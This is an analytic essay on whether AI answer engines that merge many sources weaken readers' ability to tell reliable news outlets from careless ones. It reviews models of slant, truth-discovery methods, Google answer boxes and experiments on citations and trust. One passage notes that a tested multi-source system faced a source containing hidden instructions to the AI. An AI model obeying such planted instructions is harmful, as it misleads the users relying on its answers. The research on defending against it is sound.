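Suppose readers put the chance that the town's water is safe at 75%. An excellent outlet always discovers the truth, while an ordinary one gets it right 80% of the time. Readers start with even odds that the Courier is excellent. An excellent outlet would report unsafe water 25% of the time. An ordinary outlet that honestly reported its findings would report unsafe water 35% of the time, because some of its alarms would be false. Readers who see an alarm should therefore lower the chance that the Courier is excellent from 50% to 42%, and readers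 who see a reassuring story should raise it to 54%.

If the Courier is an ordinary outlet and its own evidence points to unsafe water, it should put the chance of danger at 57%, but it will still look better if it reports that the water is safe.

This reverses if the Courier expects readers to learn the truth. An excellent outlet never makes a mistake, so readers who discover an error know that the Courier isn't excellent. Reporting its alarming evidence then leaves the Courier with an average reputation of 0.32, compared with 0.24 for reassuring readers. Gentzkow and Shapiro concluded that slant should be weaker where readers get independent evidence of what happened, and that competition between separately owned outlets can reduce slant by making exposure more likely.

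Readers of a merged answer may learn that the water was unsafe without learning that the Courier had called it safe, which removes this discipline. But the temptation to flatter readers' beliefs also depends on their noticing the Courier's name. An outlet they never see gains nothing from flattery and has more reason to write whatever the engine is likely to select.

Readers do see the engine's name, so the temptation to slant could instead move to the company that runs it. If users judge quality by agreement with their own beliefs, that company has the same reason to slant answers as the Courier had. It could also tailor answers to each user, whereas a newspaper prints one version for everybody.

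### Recovering track records from many answers

The arithmetic for a single answer leaves out what someone could learn from thousands. Suppose the Courier appears in many ten-outlet answers, alongside nine different outlets each time. If it is careless, 18.75% of the claims in those answers will be false, compared with 16.25% if it is careful, a small but detectable difference.

If each claim carried the Courier's name, an analyst would need about 20 fact-checked claims to judge the Courier correctly 95% of the time. Without the names, the analyst would need about 2,500, or about 6,000 if the engine also turned 20% of claims false. No ordinary reader will check thousands of claims, but a company that answers millions of questions a day could have them checked.

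Each outlet has to appear alongside different outlets in different answers. If the same ten always appear together, the analyst can learn how many of them are careless but never which ones. The source lists also have to be accurate, and current lists have gaps. *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results* found that the average answer from Gemini or Perplexity's Sonar models left about three relevant websites uncited.

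An analyst who can see what each outlet claimed may need far fewer checks. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) studied errors in medical records and showed how to estimate each observer's error rate without knowing the right answers. The method starts by guessing the answers, for example by taking the majority view, and scores the observers against that guess. It then guesses again, giving more weight to observers who scored well, and repeats both steps until the results stop changing.

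Computer scientists later developed the same idea for websites and databases under the name truth discovery. Li, Gao and colleagues (2015), in *A Survey on Truth Discovery*, illustrate it with three sources that disagree about where six politicians were born:

| Politician | Source 1 | Source 2 | Source 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| George Washington | Virginia | Virginia | Maryland |
| Abraham Lincoln | Illinois | Kentucky | Kentucky |
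| Mahatma Gandhi | Delhi | Porbandar | Mumbai |
| John Kennedy | Texas | Massachusetts | Massachusetts |
| Barack Obama | Kenya | Hawaii | Kenya |
| Franklin Roosevelt | Georgia | New York | New York |

A majority vote gets Obama's birthplace wrong because two of the three sources give Kenya, and it produces no winner for Gandhi. Source 2 is right about all six, and a method that had learned to give it enough weight would choose Hawaii.

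The table alone doesn't show whether Source 2 or Source 3 is more reliable. They agree with each other three times, and Source 1 agrees with each of them once. Someone who didn't already know the answers would have as much reason to trust Source 3, which says Washington was born in Maryland and Obama in Kenya. Checking a single answer, such as Washington's birthplace, would give a reason to prefer Source 2. Truth discovery sometimes needs a few checked claims like this, but it can use them to assess many others.

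Researchers have since adapted the approach to the systems behind answer engines. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability* (2024) used 200 questions from each of three datasets to estimate how reliable its simulated sources were, then tested the system on another 1,400.

*Incentive-Aligned Multi-Source LLM Summaries* (Jiang, Feng and Mehta, 2025) proposes a system designed to give sources a reason to be accurate. It judges each source on claims drawn only from the other sources, so no source can choose the claims it is judged on. A language model records whether the source supports or contradicts each claim. The source gains points for agreeing with others about the same claim and loses points when its verdict on one claim matches their verdicts on unrelated claims, so it can't raise its score by supporting everything. Sources that score too low don't appear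 in the answer, and in the paper's formal model this makes honest reporting the best strategy.

The researchers tested the system on questions with seven sources each. Two sources gave wrong answers, and one of those also contained hidden instructions to the AI. The system answered 72.3% of one set of questions correctly, compared with 25.1% for an ordinary summary, and 77.1% of another set, compared with 15.6%. However, the researchers had used a language model to write the sources, including four close paraphrases of a correct answer, so the test guaranteed an honest majority. The method cost about $0.07 per question, which is a lot for a free search engine, although the engine could run it on a sample of questions and store the scores.

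The guarantee of honesty assumes that sources make mistakes independently, which fails when websites copy one another. A rival that tested the right pipe would look unreliable because it would disagree with the Courier's false story and its two copies. Jiang and colleagues showed that four sources contradicting every claim earned scores close to zero, but copying a plausible falsehood is harder to detect than contradicting everything.

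Kuhle (2026), in *AI-Augmented Research*, calculated how much copying a summary can withstand. The model concerns research papers, some of which do independent work while the rest adopt a single AI system's answer. The summary reports the majority view. Let q be the chance that an independent paper is right and s the share of papers that copy the AI. When the AI is wrong, only q(1 − s) of the papers are right, so they keep their majority only if

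s < 1 − 1/(2q)

If independent papers are right 95% of the time, the summary remains reliable until 47% of papers copy the AI. If they are right 70% of the time, the limit is 29%. Above that limit, the summary is only as reliable as the AI, and any mistake in it reaches every reader.

If the AI also acts as a referee and rejects half of the papers that disagree with it, the limit for papers that are right 95% of the time drops from 47% to 30%, because the rejected papers could have corrected it. The simplest remedy, in Kuhle's view, is for the summary to draw on a preprint server, where researchers post papers that no referee has screened. This restores the 47% limit but can't raise it. To stay reliable beyond that limit, the system would have to give copied papers less weight, which requires information about where each paper's answer came from.

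An answer engine can track which source supplied which information, since it retrieves pages separately before merging them. *Paying for Information, Not for Clicks* (2026) proposes a system that breaks articles into facts and lists the publishers that reported each one. The model cites the facts it used, so the company can divide payment among those publishers, including any whose articles the search did not retrieve. The same list could help divide blame, although it doesn't show who discovered a fact and who copied it.

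The information needed to track sources can survive merging, but it may end up with the company that runs the engine instead of with readers. According to *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results*, how much of its search record a company discloses is an engineering choice. Outsiders who see only the answer and an incomplete list of links can't repeat the company's calculations.

### When everyone follows the best record

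Even complete and accurate track records can mislead a community that relies on them too soon. Goldman thought track records might be a novice's best evidence about experts. In *Track Records*, Huang used a computer simulation to test what happens when the experts themselves use track records and everyone can see everyone else's full record.

The simulated researchers try to find out how often a biased coin lands heads. They consider six possibilities, from never to always in steps of 20 percentage points. In each round, every researcher tosses the coin once and updates their beliefs, some with more random error than others. They also predict the next toss, and each researcher's average accuracy becomes their public track record.

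Huang compared two versions of the model, averaging the results of 600 runs of 100 rounds each. In the first, the researchers rank one another by track record but rely only on their own tosses. In the second, they also move their beliefs towards those of the researchers with the best records. The most selective consult only the top 5% of the community, and the least selective consult the top half. The weight they give to others' opinions varies at random.

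Learning from the best made the community less accurate on average. It also made the most consulted researchers less likely to hold the most accurate beliefs, so an outsider who trusted them would have done worse.

Huang traces the problem to luck in the early rounds. After a few tosses, some researchers have excellent records by chance. Others adopt their opinions, and soon everyone believes much the same thing. Longer records can't correct this, because the researchers' beliefs now differ too little. If the true chance of heads is 70%, it would take thousands of tosses to tell a researcher who believes 70% from one who believes 72%.

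Huang tried two remedies. When the researchers in the model consulted no one until round 51, accuracy improved greatly, and recognition matched accuracy more closely. When half of them chose whom to consult at random, both measures improved, but accuracy rose much less because some researchers were now learning from people with poor records.

Other models have more optimistic results. In one by Bruner and Holman, which Huang discusses, people learn slowly whom to consult and see only the results of those they have already asked. The unreliable people end up relying on the reliable ones. *The emergent basis of expert trust* also found that a community could settle on its most accurate members through simple learning from experience, and that pooling information about reputation improved this process. The danger in Huang's model therefore seems to come from how quickly people act on shared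 records and how strongly they copy the leaders, rather than from the sharing itself.

If outlets kept reporting independently, an answer engine that favours those with the best records would resemble Huang's first version, in which recognition tracked accuracy well. It would begin to repeat the failure if reporters took their facts from its answers. An outlet that was lucky early on would then shape what other outlets published, their agreement would seem to confirm its stories, and the engine would have less and less evidence for correcting its ranking.

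Too little checking could have a similar effect. In another part of Kuhle's model, readers have limited attention and can ignore a paper, check it or trust it unchecked. As AI makes papers easier to write and their number grows, readers ignore unknown authors, stop checking established ones and check a shrinking range in between. An engine that limited its checking in the same way would gather no new evidence about outlets at the top or bottom of its ranking.

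Outlets may also manage their records deliberately. Fan (2026) used three mathematical models in *Regulating Strategic Track-Record Building* and found that track records help novices, but that an expert can influence a novice's decision by building a record strategically, even when the novice can see all of it. An outlet might publish hundreds of accurate train times and football scores so that readers later believe its false political story. Fan concludes that only rules set by institutions can prevent this kind of influence. An answer engine could set such a rule by keeping separate records for each subject.

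Huang's remedies may be easier for an engine to apply than for a scientific community. Researchers have little reason to consult colleagues with poor records to preserve variety, even if everyone would benefit if someone did. An engine chooses sources for all its users, so it could reserve some places for new or low-ranked outlets, and wait for a long record before promoting or dropping any outlet. Some users would get slightly worse answers in the meantime. Waiting is practical only where the truth emerges often, as with weather forecasts and sports results. An outlet that investigates corruption may publish a few major stories a year, and some may take a decade to settle.

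## What search engines and answer boxes did before chatbots

Even before chatbots, many people who opened a story on an outlet's own website could not name the outlet a day later. The calculations above, however, assume that readers who see the Courier's name still remember it when the claim proves false.

### Who remembers where a story came from

Kalogeropoulos and Newman (2017), in *‘I Saw the News on Facebook’*, measured this with a panel run by the polling company YouGov, whose members had agreed to have their browsing recorded. For four weeks in March and April 2017, YouGov recorded when panel members in Britain spent at least five seconds on a story at one of about 20 leading news sites, and whether they had come from another page on the same site, a search engine or social media.

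Between 10 and 48 hours later, YouGov showed them the headline and asked whether they remembered reading the story. About 95% did. They then picked the website from a list and said how they had come across the story. 1,609 adults completed 3,128 surveys, with at least 1,000 for each route.

| How the reader reached the story | Named the right outlet | Named it when it was their main news source | Remembered how they reached the story |
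|---|---|---|---|
| Directly | 81% | 92% | 76% |
| Through social media | 47% | 80% | 67% |
| Through a search engine | 37% | 72% | 57% |

Most people who failed to name the outlet said they couldn't remember it, and the most common wrong guess was the BBC. If one of the stories had later proved false, most of these readers wouldn't have known which outlet to blame.

People who reached a story through search or social media were 20 percentage points more likely to remember the platform than the outlet. Kalogeropoulos and Newman conclude that platforms get more credit than the publishers whose work they carry. The comparison is slightly unfair to publishers because there are fewer routes to a story than news websites, so a guess about the route is more likely to be right.

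Loyalty explains part of the gap between direct visits and searches in how often readers could name the outlet. The story came from the reader's main news source in 62% of the surveys about direct visits but 13% of those about searches. Among loyal readers, 20 points still separated direct visits from searches, so Kalogeropoulos and Newman overstate the effect of loyalty when they write that the differences almost vanish. Their figures imply that when the outlet was not the reader's main source, roughly 63% could name it after a direct visit and 32% after a search. On these numbers, loyalty accounts for between a third and a half of the gap.

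People who read more of a story were also more likely to be able to name the outlet, mainly when they hadn't gone to it directly. After a search, 45% of those who said they had read the whole story could name the outlet, compared with 22% of those who had read only the headline or a few lines. After a direct visit, the figures were 84% and 75%.

People remembered some outlets much more easily than others. Among those who came from a search engine, 61% recognised a BBC story as the BBC's and 58% a Guardian story as the Guardian's, but only 19% did so for the Mirror or the Independent. Familiarity seems to be the main reason. A little-known outlet that is consistently right will therefore struggle to build a reputation, because people won't remember reading it. BuzzFeed was a partial exception. Its bright colours, lists and quizzes were made for social media, and 68% of people who reached it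 from there could name it.

How often people remembered the outlet also depended on the subject. On social media, people could name the outlet for 57% of political stories but only 31% of entertainment and celebrity stories. The lowest figure was for explainers, which are articles that answer a common question about the news. Only 24% of people who reached an explainer from a search engine remembered the outlet. Google now shows AI Overviews most often for the kind of background question that explainers cover. Where AI Overviews replace visits to explainers, few people would have remembered the source from those visits.

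The study could not assign people to routes at random, and those who go straight to a newspaper's website may care more about where their news comes from. *News Brand Attribution in Distributed Environments* (Kalogeropoulos, Fletcher and Nielsen, 2018) analysed the same data with controls for demographics and media habits and still found that direct visitors were far more likely to name the outlet. Nielsen's *Do people know where they get their news from?* reports that people interested in news were also more likely to name it. The study covered only stories that people opened on desktop and laptop computers, so its findings don't apply to people who read a headline in a feed and scroll on. Google helped to fund the report, though the results were unfavourable to search engines.

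Defenders of answer engines can point out that nearly two-thirds of people who came from a search engine could not name the outlet, even though they had visited its website within the past two days. In the tap-water example, the gap was longer, with the Courier's correction coming four days after its story. Critics can point to the 81% of direct visitors who did remember the outlet. How much an answer engine weakens source tracking therefore depends partly on what its users would otherwise have done, since people who use a search engine are already less likely to remember the source than people who open a newspaper's home page.

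### How Google chooses an answer box, and what went wrong

An answer box shows a passage from a web page above the page's title and address, reversing the order of an ordinary search result. Google introduced these boxes in January 2014. Its systems choose which page to quote for a given question, and according to Google's *Featured snippets and your website*, publishers can opt out but can't nominate their own pages. Clicking on a box normally takes the reader to the section it quotes. When a Google speaker reads an answer box aloud, it names the source page.

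In a January 2018 blog post, Google described several errors in its answer boxes, including claims that women are evil and that Barack Obama was planning a coup. The company said it had given too little weight to the authority of sources for rare and fringe searches. It also cited a test by an outside firm, Stone Temple, which had found 97.4% of answer boxes and similar features accurate.

Answer boxes could also give a wrong answer from an accurate page. Someone who asked Google how the Romans told the time at night got a box about sundials, which don't work in the dark. Google's systems had a high-confidence match for how Romans told the time in general but not for how they did it at night, so they showed the nearest match. The page quoted in the box did explain that the Romans used water clocks at night, so a reader who opened it could see that the page was right and that Google had picked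 the wrong passage.

Answer boxes could also be one-sided. Google showed a passage in favour of keeping reptiles when people asked whether they were good pets, and a passage against it when people asked whether they were bad pets. Google said its systems sometimes selected pages because they closely matched the wording of the question. Even if each passage represented its page fairly, readers could not tell from the box that another outlet disagreed. Google said it was considering showing several boxes in such cases.

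In August 2022, Google announced that a newer AI model could check whether the words highlighted above an answer box agreed with other high-quality sources. Google did not explain in the announcement how the system tells independent agreement from copying, which is the difficulty shown by Goldman's formula. Google also trained its systems to recognise questions with a false premise. For example, when a user asked when Snoopy assassinated Abraham Lincoln, the box had given the correct date of Lincoln's death. The update cut the number of boxes shown for such questions by 40%.

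Google also penalises websites when boxes drawn from them break its rules. According to its help page, Google removes those boxes, and a site with many of them loses the chance to appear in any. One rule is that boxes on medical, scientific, historical or civic matters should not contradict well-established or expert consensus. Google thus punishes careless outlets on readers' behalf, but only mildly, since these rules do not affect a site's place in the ordinary results.

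### Experiments on answer boxes

Experiments suggest that people trusted answer boxes more than they should have. In *Featured Snippets and their Influence on Users’ Credibility Judgements*, Bink, Zimmerman and Elsweiler (2022) asked 96 people in Britain four medical questions, such as whether melatonin helps with jet lag. The correct answers came from Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence. Participants answered each question, looked at a page of ten search results, rated the credibility of every result and answered again. Each participant saw one page without a box, one with a correct box, one with a wrong box, and one with a box that contradicted their first answer.

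| Page of results | Correct answers before | Correct answers after |
|---|---|---|
| No answer box | 69.8% | 65.6% |
| Correct box | 60.4% | 75.0% |
| Wrong box | 62.5% | 32.3% |
| Box contradicting the participant's first answer | 60.4% | 54.2% |

A single wrong box cut the number of people with the right answer from 60 to 31 out of 96. It also raised participants' average confidence from 3.4 to 4.9 on a seven-point scale, as much as a correct box did. The smaller changes in the table deserve less weight, because the published significance tests appear to count each answer ten times, once for every search result on the page.

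On an 11-point scale, participants gave answer boxes an average credibility of 7.8, compared with 6.5 for an ordinary result at the top of the page. They rated wrong boxes higher (8.5) than correct ones (6.8). The experiment used only a few passages, so this difference may reflect how those passages were written, but the experiment found no evidence that participants could spot a false box.

Readers may have paid some attention to names. The results they found credible included pages from the National Health Service, and those they distrusted included pages from eBay. Bink and colleagues report a large difference in ratings between credible and non-credible sources (7.7 against 5.0), but they had sorted the pages into these groups using the participants' own ratings, so some difference was inevitable. Participants also couldn't open the pages, so they couldn't check an answer box in the most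 obvious way.

A later experiment by Bink, Schwarz and colleagues (2023), reported in *Investigating the Influence of Featured Snippets on User Attitudes*, removed that restriction. It covered three topics on which reasonable people disagree: school uniforms, intellectual property rights, and whether obesity is a disease. The 182 participants had no strong opinion on their assigned topic. Each saw an answer box that argued for or against, followed by a balanced set of nine ordinary results, and could open any of them.

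On a seven-point scale, people who saw an answer box in favour shifted by 0.55 points towards agreement, and those who saw one against shifted by 0.28 points towards disagreement. Many also took up the kind of argument the box used, such as an economic or moral one. Of the 99 people who could be scored on this and hadn't already used that kind of argument, 32 used it afterwards. The researchers compared this with a chance rate of one in seven because they had sorted arguments into seven kinds. That benchmark is rough, since some kinds come to mind more easily than others on a given topic.

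Only 17.6% of participants opened any page, and about half of all clicks went to the box's source page. A few participants did judge the source, including one who remarked that the box "did not seem like it came from a reputable source". The experiment can't show how much of the influence came from the box's format, because every participant saw a box and it was always the first result.

Experiments on voting found larger effects, but under more artificial conditions. In *The Answer Bot Effect (ABE)*, Epstein, Lee and colleagues (2022) ran three experiments with 1,736 Americans, who read about the two main candidates in Australia's 2010 election and said whom they would vote for. Answer boxes shifted voting preferences by as much as 38.6%. In a simulation of Amazon's Alexa, which gave one spoken answer with no list of results, a single biased answer shifted them by more than 40%. But participants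 had barely heard of the candidates, while real voters know more about theirs. One answer box also contained the statement that Julia Gillard was the better candidate, and real answer boxes are rarely that direct.

AI-written text has since produced the same shift in attitudes. Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) found in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* that summaries on mock search pages moved readers towards the position the summaries took. All of these experiments measured what people believed, not whether they remembered which website had persuaded them.

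### Who got the credit for Wikipedia's work

Google's reuse of Wikipedia is the best early evidence on that question. In 2012, Google's search results began to include knowledge panels, which are boxes that summarise facts about a person, place or thing. The panels often contained text from Wikipedia, which Google had also used to help build the database behind them.

McMahon, Johnson and Hecht (2017), in *The Substantial Interdependence of Wikipedia and Google*, wrote a browser extension that secretly removed Wikipedia material from Google's results. They first installed it on the computers of 22 people at their university for two to three weeks. Of this group's visits to Wikipedia, 84.5% came from Google. Google also benefited from Wikipedia, as people clicked on something 26.1% of the time when results pages included Wikipedia links, but only 14.0% of the time when the extension hid those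 links.

In a second study, 224 people recruited online used Google to answer seven questions. For about half of them, the extension hid the panels and direct answers that drew on Wikipedia but left the ordinary links in place. This group visited Wikipedia after 20.5% of the relevant searches, compared with 11.1% for people who could see the panels.

The researchers also asked participants where they had found each piece of information. Participants named Google in 52% of replies when the panels were visible and in 9% when the extension hid them. They named Wikipedia in 22% of replies with the panels visible and in 34% with them hidden.

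People who credited Google had some reason to, since they had read the information on Google's page. Google also didn't always name a source. In the first study, only 7% of the direct answers people saw lacked a source, but the individual facts listed in panels almost never had one. One likely reason is that some of these facts came from Wikidata, Wikipedia's sister database, whose licence lets anyone reuse its contents without credit.

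Wikipedia depends on visits because its readers become its editors, and almost 60% of its revenue came from donation banners on its pages. People at the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs the site, worried about a "paradox of reuse", in which Wikipedia improves other companies' products and those products then give people less reason to visit it. McMahon and colleagues measured the loss of visits but did not test whether fewer visits lead to worse articles.

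AI Overviews have continued the loss. Search engines are still the main way people reach Wikipedia, bringing almost 78% of its incoming traffic according to *Navigating Knowledge* (2025). *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) compared about half a million English Wikipedia articles with their German versions, and a similar number with their French versions. The comparison relied on Google launching AI Overviews in the United States in May 2024 but not in the European Union until 2025.

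Visits from search engines fell in all three languages during 2024, but by about 5% more in English, or roughly 100 million visits a month. The effect on searches that produced an overview was probably larger, because only about 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States and most searches there did not show one. The comparison assumes that nothing else reduced English traffic more than German or French traffic after May 2024.

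### One page, one name and wording to check

Answer boxes were influential, sometimes wrong and seldom checked, but they were easy to check. Suppose Google had answered the neighbour's question about tap water with a box that quoted the Courier. The neighbour would have seen the Courier's sentence with the paper's name beneath it, and could have reached that sentence in the original story with one click. The neighbour could then have worked out whether the Courier had published a false claim or Google had quoted it misleadingly, for example by leaving out a later statement that the sample came from a disused pipe.

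When an answer combines text from several pages, a sentence in it may not appear on any of the linked pages. A reader who opens them all still has to judge whether a difference in wording is a harmless paraphrase or a serious mistake.

The box also had weaknesses. The page Google selected for it might have been from one of the websites that copied the Courier. And because the box quoted only one page, it gave only one view, as with the reptiles. A merged answer can set out both sides, provided it reports the disagreement and names who holds each view.

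Knowledge panels were more like today's AI answers than boxes that quoted a single page were, because they combined facts from different places and gave no source for most of them. The shift of credit from Wikipedia to Google is therefore a better guide to the effects merged answers may have than the experiments on single-page boxes.

Everyone in the 2017 study had opened the outlet's page, where its name and design were in view, yet only 37% of those who came from a search could name it. People who read a merged answer without opening any sources see much less of the outlets behind it, so they will probably remember them less often. Researchers could test this by combining a survey like YouGov's with browsing records such as those in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026), which cover 900 Americans for a month and show when an AI Overview appeared.

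## Experiments on whether source names and citations change what people believe

Forgetting which outlet published a story does readers little harm if the outlet's name would not have changed what they believed. People who doubt that answer engines erode the public's ability to track reliable sources think the name usually makes no difference to what readers believe. Their best evidence comes from experiments on social media and web browsing that predate answer engines.

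### Making publishers more visible

Facebook and YouTube came under pressure to act against misinformation but did not want to decide what was true, so they told users more about where content came from. Facebook added encyclopedia entries about the websites behind shared articles, and YouTube added notices to videos from government-funded organisations. Neither company published figures on whether this worked.

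Dias, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Emphasizing publishers does not effectively reduce susceptibility to misinformation*, tested whether making a headline's publisher more visible helps people tell true headlines from false ones. They ran six studies with nearly 7,000 Americans. In the first, 562 people rated the accuracy of 24 real headlines, half true and half false, laid out as Facebook posts. One group saw no publisher, a second saw the website's address in small grey type, as on Facebook, and a third also saw a large banner with the publisher's logo. All three groups were about equally good at telling the headlines apart. A second study compared the grey type with the banner among 1,845 people and again found no difference. The banner did not help supporters of either party, or people with or without a college degree.

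Three further surveys help explain why the names made no difference. Some participants rated how much they trusted outlets, while others rated the plausibility of headlines without knowing who had published them. Headlines from distrusted outlets tended to look implausible even without a name. Across 600 headlines from 60 outlets, the correlation between trust in the outlet and the plausibility of its unlabelled headlines was 0.53 in one sample and 0.43 in another. For most headlines, the name therefore added little to what readers already thought.

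The last study, with 2,007 people, found that source names did affect belief when trust in the source didn't match the headline's plausibility. Naming a distrusted website lowered belief in its plausible headlines, and naming a mainstream outlet raised belief in its implausible ones.

The first two results therefore support sceptics less than they seem to. A headline keeps the outlet's own wording, and lurid wording gives readers a clue about who wrote it. An answer engine removes that clue by rewriting claims from every outlet in much the same tone. The outlet's name might then be the only sign that a claim is doubtful, so losing it could matter more in a merged answer than in a Facebook post. This is an inference, because nobody in these studies read a merged answer.

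Dias and colleagues also argue that drawing attention to source names could do harm. They fact-checked the 120 headlines from distrusted websites that participants had found plausible, and judged 65 entirely true and 34 at least partly false. They could not settle the other 21. Naming the websites would therefore have lowered belief in nearly twice as many true headlines as false ones.

But readers can make good use of a source's name without rejecting the headline. Of the headlines the researchers could confirm as true or false, 34% contained a falsehood, close to the 30% error rate of the careless outlets in the earlier calculation. Someone who becomes a little less sure of such a headline is reasoning correctly, even though it is usually true.

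### Labels that rate outlets

A source's name helps only readers who already know something about the outlet, but a label can inform readers who don't. In *News credibility labels have limited average effects on news diet quality*, Aslett, Guess and colleagues (2022) tested NewsGuard, a browser extension that puts a green shield beside links to websites its raters consider reliable and a red one beside links to those they consider unreliable. The shields appear in search results and social media feeds, so people see them during ordinary browsing.

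In May and June 2020, the researchers offered a randomly chosen group of Americans an incentive to install the extension. The second survey was completed by 3,337 people, and 968 participants also shared their browsing records. About 80% of those who received the offer had the extension running both times the researchers checked. After roughly three weeks, the labels had not measurably changed how much unreliable news people read, how much they trusted the media, or how much they believed popular false stories about Covid-19 and the Black Lives Matter movement. The study was large enough to rule out all but very small average effects.

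Most participants had little room for improvement, because more than 65% had not visited any unreliable news sites in the weeks before the experiment. But the labels may have helped the tenth of participants with the worst news diets, raising the average reliability score of the news they read by 5.4%. The free labels disappeared on 1 July, when NewsGuard began charging for the extension, yet the estimated improvement grew to 8.6% over the next two weeks.

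The improvement outlasted the labels, as one would expect if people had learned which outlets to avoid. This is some of the closest experimental evidence of source tracking, but it is weak because the group had only about 100 people and the researchers divided the sample into tenths after finding no overall effect, which makes a chance result more likely.

*AI Credibility Signals Outrank Institutions and Engagement in Shaping News Perception* (Hoq, Facciani and Weninger, 2025) reports an experiment with 1,000 people in which AI-generated credibility scores shown with individual stories changed how people judged political news more than likes and shares did. Readers can follow such a score without knowing anything about the publisher, so it may change their beliefs without teaching them which sources to trust.

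### Whether people trust an answer more when it has citations

For *Human Trust in AI Search* (2025), Li and Aral took answers to nine questions from the forerunner of Google's AI Overviews and showed them to 4,927 Americans in March and April 2024. The questions covered subjects such as gun control, inflation and vaccines for adults. Different groups saw the same text with different additions, such as links to sources, and rated it on seven-point scales. The researchers combined ratings of accuracy, believability, bias, completeness and trustworthiness into one measure of trust.

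| Change to the answer | Trust | Willingness to share |
|---|---|---|
| Adding links to sources | +0.09 | +0.12 |
| Replacing one good link with a bad one | −0.02 (not significant) | −0.01 (not significant) |
| Saying that few users found such answers helpful, instead of most | −0.21 | −0.29 |
| Highlighting only doubtful statements, instead of both doubtful and supported ones | −0.34 | −0.49 |

The links had a small effect, larger among people without a college degree. Broken or irrelevant links made no detectable difference. Participants paid most attention to the first answer they saw, but a bad link there did not lower their trust in that answer or in later ones.

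Li and Aral call this effect a "veneer of rigor". Their test was fairly mild, because they replaced only one link in an answer, and a participant who tried another might have found that it worked. An error in one of Google's own answers provided a harsher test. The answer, about fighting inflation, included measures for fighting deflation, such as cutting taxes, and linked to an article called "7 Ways Governments Fight Deflation". Adding the links still raised trust in that answer, and inflation was one of only three topics on which the increase was statistically significant.

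The other rows of the table suggest that participants were not simply inattentive. The percentages of satisfied users, which were invented for the experiment, affected trust more than the links did. The highlighting had the largest effect. It marked statements in green where Google had found similar content elsewhere, and in orange where it had found conflicting content or nothing relevant. Participants responded to this warning, which they could see on the page, but they had to open a link to learn that it was bad.

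In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 people each asked a chatbot ten questions of their own and rated their trust in the answers from 1 to 10. The answers came with zero, one or five citations. Each citation was a number that showed a web address when participants hovered over it. Some participants got addresses from a Google search for the answer, while others got irrelevant addresses taken at random from citations for other people's questions.

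Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. After adjusting for differences such as age and education, the researchers estimated that relevant citations raised trust by 0.39 points. The estimate for random citations was 0.27 points lower, a gain of only 0.13. The paper's claim that even random citations raise trust is therefore based on a small difference.

Participants also probably did not distinguish between the two kinds of citation, because they had to hover over citations to tell them apart and did so in fewer than 10% of the answers that had any. Checking could explain the whole gap only if it lowered trust in the checked answers by nearly three points, but answers whose random citations people had checked averaged 7.55, only about 0.6 points below the average for all answers with citations. The gap may instead reflect chance differences between the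 people in each group. The published analysis makes such differences look more meaningful than they are because it treats 3,040 ratings from 303 people as independent.

### What happens when people check

In the experiment by Ding and colleagues, people checked few answers, but 42% of those who saw citations checked at least once. The share was 58% among people who got five citations at a time and 25% among those who got one. People gave lower ratings to the answers they checked, but the experiment can't show whether they disliked what they found or checked because they already had doubts.

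The researchers expected people who discovered a random citation to trust the chatbot less on later questions, but found no such drop. The number of cases was small, and people may not have been able to tell from a glance at the web address that the citation was irrelevant. Still, this is one of the few attempts to measure whether a bad experience affects readers' later trust.

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that providing sources made people less likely to rely on wrong answers and more likely to rely on right ones. Its discussion adds that broken or worthless links would presumably not have this benefit. Measuring trust alone is therefore not enough to evaluate citations, because they can help readers if they raise trust only in correct answers, but not if they raise it equally in all answers.

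*Trust Me on This* (Łajewska and Balog, 2026) compared several kinds of explanation that can accompany an answer. Attributing the answer to a source increased trust the most, but only on factual or technical questions. On subjective questions, people largely ignored the source.

Interviews suggest why the presence of citations alone reassures people. Participants in *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) saw sources as proof of a claim, and several took them as evidence that the AI system had done some research. One wanted answers to include "three different places, three different sources". In the tap-water example, the Courier's false story and the two websites that copied it would meet that request. Several participants also doubted that AI systems could reliably supply genuine sources, because they had come across invented or inaccessible links.

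### Which answers people prefer

*Search Arena* (2025) analyses votes from a website where users put their own questions to two AI search systems and choose the better answer. Users preferred answers with more citations, and irrelevant citations (coefficient 0.27) helped an answer almost as much as supporting ones (0.29). Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect.

Yang (2025), in *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems*, used the same data to test whether the news outlets an answer cited affected users' preferences. The data contained 366,087 citations from 12 models made by OpenAI, Google and Perplexity, and 9% of the citations were to news outlets. In 1,534 comparisons, both answers cited at least one news outlet and the user picked a winner. Neither the quality nor the political leaning of the outlets had a significant effect on the choice, but users tended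 to pick longer answers.

Sceptics can reasonably cite this result, since users saw two answers side by side and had a good opportunity to favour the better-sourced one. But few of them were choosing between high-quality and low-quality news outlets. Depending on the company, 90% to 96% of the rated news citations went to high-quality outlets, and no more than 1.2% went to right-leaning ones. With so little variation, Yang's analysis could easily have missed a real preference. Most of the questions were also about topics like technology, sport and entertainment, where users may care less about an outlet's politics. Votes also show which answer users liked, which may differ from what they believed.

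People who ask about research seem more demanding about citations. In *SciArena* (2025), which collected similar votes on questions about scientific literature, users clearly preferred relevant and correctly attributed citations. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found that human judges of answers to research questions preferred fewer citations from a wider range of sources, and penalised answers whose in-text citations did not match the reference list. Readers can spot such a mismatch without opening a link, which fits the response to highlighting in Li and Aral's experiment.

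### Persuasion without a familiar name

An answer can change people's minds even if they know nothing about its sources. In Xu and colleagues' experiment, 2,004 American adults saw mock search pages about raw milk, fluoride in water, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Each page listed four results that described benefits, four that described harms and four that were neutral. Most participants also saw an AI summary, which drew only on those results but mentioned either the benefits alone or the harms alone.

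A summary of benefits moved attitudes 0.38 points in favour on a six-point scale, compared with pages that had no summary, and a summary of harms moved them 0.40 points against. Only the summaries of harms significantly changed what people intended to do or which policies they supported. Everything in the summaries also appeared in the results below them, so they persuaded people through what they selected and how they presented it. Summaries in the middle of the page were also persuasive, but those at the top had a stronger effect on attitudes.

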